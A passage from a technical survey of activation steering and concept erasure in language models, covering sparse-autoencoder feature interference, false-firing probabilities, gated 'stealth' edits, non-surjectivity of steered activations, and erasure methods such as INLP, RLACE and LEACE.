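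Miller and colleagues also simulated 12 directions in 8 dimensions and found a smaller gap for dictionaries with lower coherence. Coherence was 0.138 in their random dictionary and 0.071 in their most orthogonal one. The Welch minimum for a dictionary of this size is 0.045, about a third of the 0.125 expected by chance. For the large dictionary, the minimum is 96% of the chance value, so a real SAE of that size would have far less room to reduce coherence than the simulation had.

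### Training for orthogonality

The main experiment tested whether making an SAE's directions more orthogonal improves edits. Miller and colleagues further trained a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematical problems, adding a penalty equal to λ times the sum of squared dot products between different directions. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, froze its directions and fine-tuned the language model around it. All information had to pass through the SAE, which kept only 20 features active per token.

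They did this for λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Overlap fell as the penalty increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, didn't change significantly, and neither did scores on a test of how well short descriptions matched the features.

The edits used 12 features that each represented a man's first name, such as Mike or Jason. Each name appeared in 30 word problems, and each edit swapped its feature for one of the other 11, which gave 3,960 cases. A successful edit would make the model use the new name and still solve the problem as before. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same, and the old name almost never appeared.

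This is mainly a gain in completeness. Two other measures come closer to measuring selectivity. The first is the share of the unedited answer's tokens that also appear, in the same order, in the edited answer. The second is how much the mix of active SAE features differs between the two answers, where 0 means no difference. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strictest penalty, including results for smaller sets of animal and location words.

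| Swapped words | Text in common, no penalty | Text in common, strictest | Feature difference, no penalty | Feature difference, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 0.763 | 0.773 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Animals | 0.761 | 0.819 | 0.259 | 0.246 |
| Locations | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.236 | 0.182 |

For names, both improvements are small, and the two milder penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures. The animal answers clearly shared more text, and the location answers had a clearly smaller feature difference, but neither set clearly improved on both measures.

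Miller and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the word problems is a weak test of side effects, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the person's name. Swapping concepts that affect the answer, or checking closely related concepts, would be a harder test. They also used only one SAE per penalty, and the error bars cover the choice of problems but not the variation between training runs. A second experiment, in Llama 3.2 1B, makes a chance result less likely. Stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably.

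One possible reason the penalty helped, even though the best packing is barely better than chance, is that trained dictionaries start out with more overlap than random ones, which leaves the penalty something to remove. Another is that the strictest penalty left only about two thirds as many features in use. If the unpenalised SAE used all 65,536, the most strictly penalised one used about 43,700, and the minimum spill-over among the features in use falls from 27 to 18 times the squared edit. Part of the improvement may therefore come from storing fewer concepts instead of arranging the same number better.

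When Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still gave the right answer, 624 pages. Later layers had fitted the new concept into a sentence that needed a person, which a linear readout of separate concepts wouldn't explain.

### Effective interference

The coherence in the theorem weights every pair of features equally, including pairs that never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) object in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlap matters in the data only when both features are active. Most pairs are almost never active together. If an SAE has 16,384 features and 40 are active for each token, the average pair is active together about six times in a million tokens.

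They therefore define the effective interference between features i and j as

I = cosine × co-activation frequency × conditional magnitude

The co-activation frequency is the share of tokens on which both features are active. The conditional magnitude is the average product of their two values on those tokens. Here are three pairs with the same cosine and invented values for the rest:

| Pair | Cosine | Co-activation frequency | Conditional magnitude | Effective interference |
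|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | 0.3 | 10% | 4 | 0.12 |
| Politeness and chess notation | 0.3 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.0012 |
| Two rare but strong features | 0.3 | 0.1% | 400 | 0.12 |

The first pair interferes a hundred times as much as the second, although the directions overlap by the same amount in both pairs. The third pair has the same effective interference as the first, but for a different reason, which is why Costa and Tolooshams recommend reporting the three factors separately as well as their product. Effective interference would be proportional to the cosine if the product of the last two factors were the same for every pair. Using a purely geometric measure implicitly assumes this.

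The definition comes from the length of the SAE's output. Suppose that two active features contribute 4f₁ and 3f₂, with a cosine of 0.3 between the directions. The squared length of the sum is

4² + 3² + 2 × 0.3 × 4 × 3 = 32.2

instead of the 25 it would be if the directions were perpendicular. The extra 7.2 is twice the interaction between the two features on this token, and effective interference is the average interaction over all tokens. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative value that they partly cancel.

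### How sparse autoencoders handle overlap

Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features. During training, the overall squared overlap between directions rose, but squared effective interference peaked and then fell. The SAEs were separating features that occur together while letting others overlap more. Someone measuring only the overall overlap would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

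The mathematics of training explains this for a simple SAE in which the encoder and decoder use the same unit directions and there is no added constant. If only features i and j are active, with values zᵢ and zⱼ, one small training step of size η multiplies their cosine by about

1 − 2η‖zᵢfᵢ − zⱼfⱼ‖²

This pushes the two directions towards a right angle, but only on tokens where both are active. The derivation doesn't cover larger sets of active features, but the experiments, with about 40, showed the same tendency.

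Most SAEs in use have separate encoder and decoder directions. In these SAEs, decoder directions of features that often occur together tended to have positive cosines, so their contributions reinforced each other. In all four types, the interactions between features, ignoring sign, amounted to about 40–50% of the output's average squared length. Independently trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B also showed substantial effective interference, generally more than the Pythia SAEs trained for the study.

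Despite this overlap, when two features often occurred together, the dot product between one feature's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction was usually close to zero. This is consistent with the Welch bound, which sets a minimum on the total spill-over of full-strength readouts but not on the spill-over between any particular pair. An encoder can therefore have little spill-over between features that are likely to be active together and more between features that rarely are. So the cosine between two decoder directions can overstate how much steering along one of them changes the SAE's readout of the other. We don't know whether the later layers of the language model respond to the features in the same way.

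### What effective interference leaves out

Effective interference describes how an SAE builds its output, and Costa and Tolooshams say that it implies nothing about the model's behaviour. Its sign doesn't show whether the interference is helpful or harmful, and even a large value doesn't show that later layers use either feature. The values are also specific to one dictionary. When they retrained one type of SAE with a different random seed, its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.55 with their closest matches in the other run.

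The measure can also fail to predict the side effects of steering, because it averages over ordinary text, while an edit can activate a concept where it would normally be absent. In the example above, politeness and chess notation hardly ever occur together, so their effective interference is tiny. But if we steer by 5 along the politeness direction while the model annotates a chess game, the chess readout rises by 1.5, as much as the formality readout would, however rarely the two concepts occur together in ordinary text.

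We could better predict an edit's side effects by using the concepts that are active on the prompts where we plan to steer. If we steer politeness in a model that annotates chess games, for example, the overlap between politeness and chess notation would matter a lot. This prediction would still leave out the tens of thousands of concepts that are absent from the prompt. Their readouts shift too, and a strong enough edit may raise some of them until the model behaves as if they were present.

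## What does high-dimensional probability say about unintended effects?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an edit along one of them usually shifts the readouts of the others only slightly. A shift still matters if it is large enough to activate a concept that was absent. Probability theory lets us estimate how often that would happen if the directions were random. It also gives a guarantee for one kind of edit, which acts on a single input and leaves all others alone.

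### How many features would an edit activate by chance?

As our own illustration, we consider a dictionary of 65,536 features in m = 2,304 dimensions, as in the previous section. We assume that every other feature has a random direction independent of the one we edit, is inactive, and fires once its readout has risen by θ. We then steer by a length δ.

1. The readout of another feature rises by δ times its cosine with the edit. This cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m = 1/48, so a typical shift is δ/48.
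2. The feature fires falsely if the shift is at least θ, which is 48θ/δ standard deviations above the mean.
3. The normal distribution gives the probability of this as p = 1 − Φ(48θ/δ).
4. The expected number of false firings is 65,535 × p.

| Edit length δ | Typical shift | Standard deviations needed | Probability per feature | Expected false firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10θ | 0.21θ | 4.8 | 0.0000008 | 0.05 |
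| 15θ | 0.31θ | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 45 |
| 20θ | 0.42θ | 2.4 | 0.008 | 540 |

Doubling the edit from 10θ to 20θ doubles the typical shift and quadruples the total squared spill-over, which the Welch bound limits, but it multiplies the false firings by about 10,000. An edit can therefore go from harmless to disruptive over a narrow range of strengths.

The longest edit with at most one expected false firing is about 11.5θ. Having sixteen times as many features would only reduce this to 10.1θ, because the tail of the normal distribution falls steeply. Doubling the number of dimensions would raise it to 16.3θ. We can't convert these figures into safe steering strengths for a real model, because the relevant θ is the rise at which later layers respond, which may differ from the threshold in an SAE's encoder.

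### Why real features break the assumption

Calculating the expected number of false firings requires assuming only that each feature is independent of the edited one. Their distribution also depends on whether the other features are independent of each other. If they are independent, an edit of 10θ causes no false firings about 95% of the time, but if they are related, false firings tend to occur together.

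Real concept directions are related in both ways. An edit of length δ = 10θ shifts a feature's readout by more than θ if the feature's cosine with the edit direction is above 0.1. The warmth vector of Scherbakov and colleagues had a median cosine of 0.163 with 1,035 other concept vectors, so an edit of that length along it would shift more than half of their readouts by more than θ.

The same contrast between random and learned directions appears in the text that models write. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models at every token along difference-of-means vectors for behaviours such as concision. Another language model rated each answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random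 directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

The side effects also tended to occur together. A single pattern, roughly the contrast between longer, more elaborate answers and shorter ones, explained about 64% of their variation. Their effective dimension, calculated with the earlier formula, was only 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling.

The calculation still predicts side effects poorly when it uses measured cosines instead of random ones. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosines are symmetric but side effects aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Such opposite signs occurred in 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. Later layers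 also transform the edit before it reaches the output. When the researchers approximated that transformation with a linear map fitted to unsteered text, they correctly predicted the sign of 68–78% of the side effects they expected to be largest, compared with 50–58% when always guessing the more common sign.

Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal, whereas Li and colleagues found a strong relation in five of six models. The difference may be explained by the prompts, since Li and colleagues used harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which was about borderline-harmful requests.

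### Separating one input from the rest

So far we have treated directions as random, but we can also treat activations as random points, one for each input. In high dimensions, a flat boundary (a hyperplane) can usually separate one of these points from all the others. This is called stochastic separation.

Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) give a short proof in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*. Let x be a random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred on the data mean, and let y be any other point in the ball. Let a hyperplane perpendicular to x lie at a fraction a of the distance from the centre to x, with a between ½ and 1.

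1. The hyperplane fails to separate the two points if x·y ≥ a(x·x).
2. For a given y, the points x that satisfy this form a ball of radius at most 1/(2a), which takes up at most (1/(2a))ⁿ of the volume.
3. If the density of x is nowhere more than 1/rⁿ times the uniform density, the probability of failure is at most (1/(2ar))ⁿ.
4. With N other points, the probability that any of them causes a failure is at most N/(2ar)ⁿ.

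With a = 0.8 and r = 0.75, the last expression is N/1.2ⁿ. In 100 dimensions, one hyperplane therefore separates x from up to 828,180 other points with 99% probability. In 50 dimensions the limit is 91 points, and in 10 dimensions the theorem can't guarantee separation from even one point at that probability.

The other points can be anywhere in the ball, but x must not be too likely to fall in any small region. In 100 dimensions, its density can still be up to 3 trillion times the uniform density. Real activations can break even this loose condition, because they may lie close to a curve or surface with few dimensions. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

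Separating two whole groups is harder. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, proves that if two classes have different means and bounded total variances, projecting onto one direction separates them with high probability in enough dimensions, provided the direction satisfies a further condition. This condition matters because projecting onto a random direction shrinks the typical spread of each class and the gap between their means at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions.

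### Intrinsic dimension

To measure the dimension that matters for separation, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, start from how often separation fails. Draw two points x and y independently from the data, measured from a chosen centre. In a later version with an adjustable threshold t, the intrinsic dimension is

n(t) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ t)

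At t = 0, the event inside P means that x lies on or beyond the hyperplane that passes through y and is perpendicular to y. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, this happens with probability exactly 1/2^(d+1), so n = d and each additional dimension halves the probability. The measure n differs from the effective dimension D used earlier, which depends only on variances.

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension at different layers of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B from 20,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. It was low in the early layers, highest about halfway through, and far below the number of coordinates throughout. At layer 18 of GPT-J, which has 4,096 coordinates, the estimate was 16.7 after they subtracted an average activation and scaled each result to length 1, and 13.9 in the feature space of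 GRACE, an earlier editing method. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), which uses other estimators, reports 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates.

### A guarantee for gated edits

Sutton and colleagues used this measure to bound how often an edit meant for one prompt affects others. Their edit has a gate. Let z be an activation after centring and scaling to length 1, and let τ be the value of z for the prompt they want to change. The edited activation is

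h′ = h + ReLU(g(z·τ − 1 + ε)) u

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, g is a large positive constant, and u is a vector optimised to produce the desired answer. If the cosine between z and τ is below 1 − ε, the edit adds nothing. They used ε = 0.005, so the gate opens only within about 6 degrees of τ.

The theorem states that the gate opens on a random prompt with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2)

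where n is the intrinsic dimension at t = 2ε(ε − 2). The proof considers two random prompts. If both open the gate, both lie within 6 degrees of τ, so they are within about 11.5 degrees of each other and have a cosine of at least 0.98. The probability that both open it is the square of the probability for one. So the chance that a random prompt opens the gate is at most the square root of the chance that two random prompts have a cosine of at least 0.98. With n = 16.7, two random prompts are that close about once in 213,000 pairs, and the bound is 0.22%.

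The researchers then inserted 10,000 gated edits at once, each correcting one factual statement. In the table, the guarantees apply to a single gate, while the measured rate is the share of prompts that open at least one of the 10,000 gates.

| Model and layer | Guarantee, Wikipedia text | Guarantee, other factual prompts | Measured, other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.08% |
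| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 0.05% | 0.48% | 0.06% |

No gate opened on the Wikipedia text, which is far better than the theorem guarantees. Its bounds for 10,000 gates add up to more than 100% in every row, so it guarantees nothing about the whole set. The bound is this loose because it covers the worst possible τ, in the most crowded part of the space. If τ is drawn at random from the same text, the average probability is at most the chance that two prompts are close, without the square root. For GPT-J, that is about 1 in 213,000.

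The gate has to be narrow, because at ε = 0.05, which opens it up to 18 degrees from τ, the guaranteed limit rose to around 10% or more in most layers. The limit also depends on the prompts. It is higher for factual statements than for Wikipedia passages, presumably because factual statements resemble each other more.

### Edits that act on every input

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, without a gate, so it affects an unrelated input with probability 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. Sutton and colleagues make the same point about ROME, a method that changes a fact by altering a weight matrix. They note that its edits act linearly on every input, and they see no way to guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact.

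They compared ROME with gated edits on perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For each edit, they measured the edited model's perplexity on text from the original model and divided it by the original model's perplexity on the same text. A ratio of 1 means no change. In Llama 3 8B, the average ratio was 1.036 for ROME and 1.0007 for gated edits. In GPT-J, it was 1.068 for ROME and 1.0008 for gated edits. Much of the small change from gated edits came from overwriting an existing neuron to make room for the gate.

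A narrow gate makes an edit selective across inputs, but not across concepts. The edit causes no spill-over on inputs that leave the gate closed, but on an input that opens it, u can shift the readouts of thousands of other features, as in the false-firing calculation. Sutton and colleagues designed each edit to change the answer to only one prompt, so they did not test whether their corrections carry over to rephrased prompts.

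Steering usually has a broader purpose, such as making a model refuse a whole category of requests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) notes that a refusal vector without a gate makes a model refuse everything. Its gate compares each activation with a direction for the category, and the results depend heavily on the threshold. The single-prompt theorem gives little assurance when the gate is wide enough to cover a category. If a gate opens up to 45 degrees from τ, two inputs that open it can be up to 90 degrees apart. If the activations are centred and spread symmetrically, about half of all pairs are within 90 degrees of each other, so the theorem guarantees only that the gate opens on at most √0.5, or 71%, of inputs.

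### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

An edit can also produce an activation that no prompt would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this is almost always the case. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, so the possible prompts are countable, and so are the activations they produce. A countable set of points has zero volume in a continuous space, so a steered activation will almost never match one of them exactly.

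A difference of means comes from the same weights as the activations, so it isn't a random vector and an argument from volume alone doesn't settle the question. The proof instead treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights. For smooth networks, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. "Almost surely" therefore refers to the random initial weights, and the proof relies on an earlier result that a finite number of training steps preserves the property. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes one token's activation match another prompt's, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

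In experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters, a search through the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones mostly came from the original prompt, and the model gave its unsteered answer to that prompt. Placing up to 64 worked examples before the prompt changed the model's behaviour much as steering did, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

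#### What follows for side effects

As a result, we can't test a steered model by finding an equivalent prompt for the original model, so we have to measure side effects with the edit in place.

The theorem does not imply side effects, because it applies to an edit of any size. Moving an activation by a billionth of its length also almost surely produces a point that no prompt reaches, yet the output would hardly change. Inserting an activation that a real prompt produced does not make an edit selective either. In the RAVEL test described earlier, replacing the whole activation for one city with that of another scored lower than making no edit.

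The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. Computers round activations to a finite set of values, so a steered activation could in principle exactly match a natural one. Mishra and colleagues found no match in a model with heavily rounded weights either, but they leave open how rounding affects the theorem and how close steered activations come to natural ones.

That distance probably matters more for side effects than whether an exact match exists. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved the model's outputs far from their usual pattern, while steering along a curve fitted to natural activations kept them closer to it.

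Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain why strong steering damages text by assuming that a model's ability to give a valid answer declines as its activations move away from the region that training produced. In their tests on two models, this ability was highest near zero steering strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Curves based on the assumption fit the results well, but this is only indirect evidence, because other causes could produce curves of the same shape. They also measure validity by adding the probabilities of just two prepared answers, one with the concept and one without, so measured validity would fall if steering made the model write an equally good answer in different words.

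## Can a concept be erased without losing what is correlated with it?

Two concepts can have perpendicular directions and still be correlated in the data. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, a model's record of someone's profession is also evidence about their gender. Erasing gender completely must therefore damage the record of profession, and no choice of direction avoids this. Weaker kinds of erasure do less damage because they leave some information about gender in place.

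### The limit set by correlation

Consider an invented set of biographies with these proportions:

| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 10% |
| Man | 10% | 40% |

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and an activation records exactly each person's gender and whether they are a nurse. If an edit removes all information about gender, a classifier that uses only the edited activation must label the same share of women and men as nurses, since any difference would reveal gender. Whatever that share is, the classifier's error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, so with equal numbers of women and men it is wrong at least 30% of the time.

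An edit can reach this limit by replacing each record with one of three labels. Female surgeons get "surgeon", a random quarter of female nurses get "nurse", and the other female nurses get "unclear". Male nurses get "nurse", a random quarter of male surgeons get "surgeon", and the other male surgeons get "unclear". In both groups, 20% of people have the label "nurse", 20% "surgeon" and 60% "unclear", so the label contains no information about gender. Profession is certain for 40% of people and can be guessed with 50% accuracy for the rest, which gives an overall accuracy of 70%.

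We can also measure the loss in bits, where one bit answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

| What the edited activation records | Bits about gender | Bits about profession | Best accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and profession | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Profession only | 0.28 | 1 | 100% |
| The three labels | 0 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Whether the job is the usual one for the person's gender | 0 | 0 | 50% |

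Any edit that erases gender completely keeps at most 0.40 bits of information about profession and loses at least 0.60, even though gender and profession share only 0.28 bits.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a more general limit. If the edited activation Z contains no information about a concept A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where X is the original activation, I(Z; X) is the information that Z retains about it, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible activations, more of them than the concept has values. It also assumes that each activation determines the concept, and that the edit depends only on the activation.

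Our example meets these conditions, and the bound is 0.72 bits. The edits in the last two rows of the table both reach it. The bound gives equal weight to every kind of information about the activation, so an edit can be optimal by this standard and still leave an activation that is useless for predicting profession.

### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

Linear erasure aims only to stop linear probes from recovering the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It trains a linear probe for the concept, ablates the probe's direction, trains a new probe on the result, and repeats until probes do no better than guessing.

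Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can take many rounds to erase a concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) tried to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations with INLP. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which looks for all the directions at once by solving a minimax game:

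max over P, min over w, of the average loss(w·Ph, z)

Here z is the concept label, w contains the weights of a probe, and P is a projection that removes a small, fixed number of dimensions. The probe is trained to minimise its loss, and P is chosen to make that minimum as large as possible. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT, RLACE came close to perfect linear erasure with a small edit, but took about a hundred times as long as their method. Fabien, of SaferAI, reported in a forum post that RLACE was also slow on the language model GPT-J and gave different results on repeated runs.

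Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method of Belrose and colleagues, replaces this search with a formula. It rests on a theorem that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (such as the logistic loss used to train probes).
- The mean activation is the same for every value of the concept.
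- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

The first condition is called linear guardedness, and equal means imply it for any convex loss. Over the examples that share one value of the concept, a linear predictor's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction, which is its prediction for the group's mean activation. If every group has the same mean, that prediction is the same for all of them, so the predictor can do no better than a constant prediction. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to a constant prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss.

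Ablation along the difference of means also makes two group means equal, as we saw earlier, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The edit reads the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, the ideal probe direction from the first section, and subtracts the matching amount of δ.

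LEACE can change activations much less than mean-centred ablation along δ. If two axes have variances of 100 and 1, and δ = (1, 1), the average squared change is 2.0 for LEACE and 50.5 for ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical when the activations are centred and whitened.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. After they erased gender from BERT's activations, the accuracy of linear probes for gender fell to chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

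### Why probes remove correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that using a probe to remove a concept damages correlated features because the probe uses them too. They prove that a gender probe can use profession even when the gender features alone classify everyone correctly. Their probe maximizes the margin between the groups, so it will use profession if that helps separate the examples closest to the boundary.

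We can see this by giving each person in our example one feature for gender and one for profession. The last two columns show each group's position, in convenient units, along the single direction that remains after an edit.

| Group | Share | Gender feature | Profession feature | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
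| Female surgeons | 10% | 3 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | −3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A probe that uses only the gender feature makes no errors, and its margin is 1. Weighting both features equally widens the margin to 1.41, the largest possible. INLP therefore removes a direction that is half gender and half profession. This moves female nurses and male surgeons to the same point, and the best accuracy on profession falls from 100% to 60%. A probe can still partly predict gender, so INLP runs another round and removes the only dimension left.

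Real activations have far more dimensions, and the proof assumes that the two concepts' features occupy separate coordinates. But Kumar and colleagues saw the same trend on four datasets, one of them synthetic. As the correlation between the concept and the main task rose, INLP removed more of the features needed for the task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

Interpretability researchers often erase a concept and take the drop in performance as a measure of how much the model uses it, which is misleading if the erasure also removes other information. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE, a linear method, to erase parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal, another linear method, raised the loss to 3.24, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Both methods had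 the same target, so at least part of the larger increase must come from removing information other than parts of speech.

Canby and colleagues reply that the critics had studied only linear removal, and only in models retrained after the edit. Counterfactual edits, which switch a concept's value, were more reliable than removal in the BERT experiment described earlier. This is a good reason to prefer switching when the aim is to change behaviour, but it only partly answers the criticism that edits damage other concepts, because removal was still more selective at the final layer. AlterRep, which switches concepts using INLP's probes, can also change correlated features that those probes have picked up.

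Switching has the advantage that it doesn't have to hide anything. We can turn the activation for a female nurse into one for a male nurse without losing her profession, so the 70% limit doesn't apply. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) shifted BERT's activations for women's biographies by the difference of means. A fixed gender classifier then classified 99.97% of them as male. A fixed profession classifier scored 78.2%, compared with 80.5% on unedited activations.

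However, switching is a poor way to hide the original value. After a similar shift in Llama-2-7B, new probes recovered the original gender with 93.8% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The shift depends on the original gender, so it probably adds information about that gender.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

In the last column of the table, women and men both have a mean of zero, so LEACE has achieved linear guardedness. Profession is still perfectly readable, because nurses have positive values and surgeons have negative ones. By the earlier argument, some information about gender must remain.

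Guessing "woman" for every positive value is right 80% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average convex loss rather than accuracy. A logistic probe would learn to give a constant answer because its loss heavily penalises confident errors on the rare extreme values. A nonlinear classifier with three thresholds can recover everyone's gender exactly.

Gender also remains visible within each profession, since female nurses are at 1 and male nurses are at 4. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some difference of this kind is unavoidable when the concept and the task are correlated, the concept is linearly guarded overall, and the task's classes still have different means. The concept's groups must then have different means within at least one of those classes. This applies to any linear eraser, including SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE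 that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task.

Even if an activation is fully independent of gender, someone may be able to infer gender by combining the activation with other information. For example, an activation that records only whether a person has the usual job for their gender contains no information about gender by itself, but anyone who also knows the person's profession can work out their gender exactly.

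He and colleagues therefore propose removing only the information in the activation about the concept that goes beyond what the task label already implies. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, equalizes the group means within each task class. In our example, it removes the gender feature and leaves the profession feature unchanged, as in the "profession only" row of the earlier table.

One test of the task-conditional version of LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. With the task-conditional version, linear models regained most of the diagnostic performance they had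 lost under ordinary LEACE, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as before.

This method suits a hospital that is willing to reveal the diagnosis, but it is the wrong choice if nobody should be able to infer the tube from the activation, because the diagnosis is strong evidence of the tube.

### Nonlinear erasure

Preventing every classifier from detecting a concept requires making the activations statistically independent of it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable in general without destroying other information, because a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form. The practical question is how close current methods come to independence on ordinary activations while preserving other information.

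In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks to reduce the dependence between activations and a concept, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures how strongly smooth nonlinear functions of the activation can correlate with functions of the concept. With suitable function classes, it is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Between rounds, their method, Obliviator, rearranges the activations to make task information easier to preserve. It works with task labels (the supervised version) or without them.

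On BERT, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance on three datasets, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The datasets were Bias in Bios and two collections of tweets, where the concept was whether a tweet used African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for race.

Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective. An encoder e turns the activation x into a code, and a decoder d reconstructs x from the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

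‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the concept separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The table compares the two methods on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. Each method's results come from the best of five training runs.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
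|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Profession accuracy before erasure was 80.5% for BERT, 84.8% for DeepSeek and 83.4% for Llama. Llama's small loss of accuracy after erasure is less impressive because more information about gender remained.

The erasure isn't complete on the tweets either. Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test of independence on 20 separate samples from each dataset. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected any remaining dependence between the code and the dialect. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other, compared with about one in each expected by chance.

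#### What the guarantee preserves

Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept C, the code retains H(X | C), the same maximum as in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. They assume that each activation is a one-to-one function of C and some remaining content U, and that U is independent of C.

The example of nurses and surgeons satisfies these assumptions if U is whether someone has the usual job for their gender. This is true of 80% of both women and men, and U and gender together determine profession. A code that contains only U allows perfect reconstruction and meets every condition of the theorem, but contains no information about profession. The guarantee therefore covers whatever is independent of the concept, which may not be what the user wants to keep.

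In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between a four-valued concept and one of three other variables. Probe accuracy for the concept stayed near chance throughout. The two uncorrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, while accuracy on the correlated one declined steadily.

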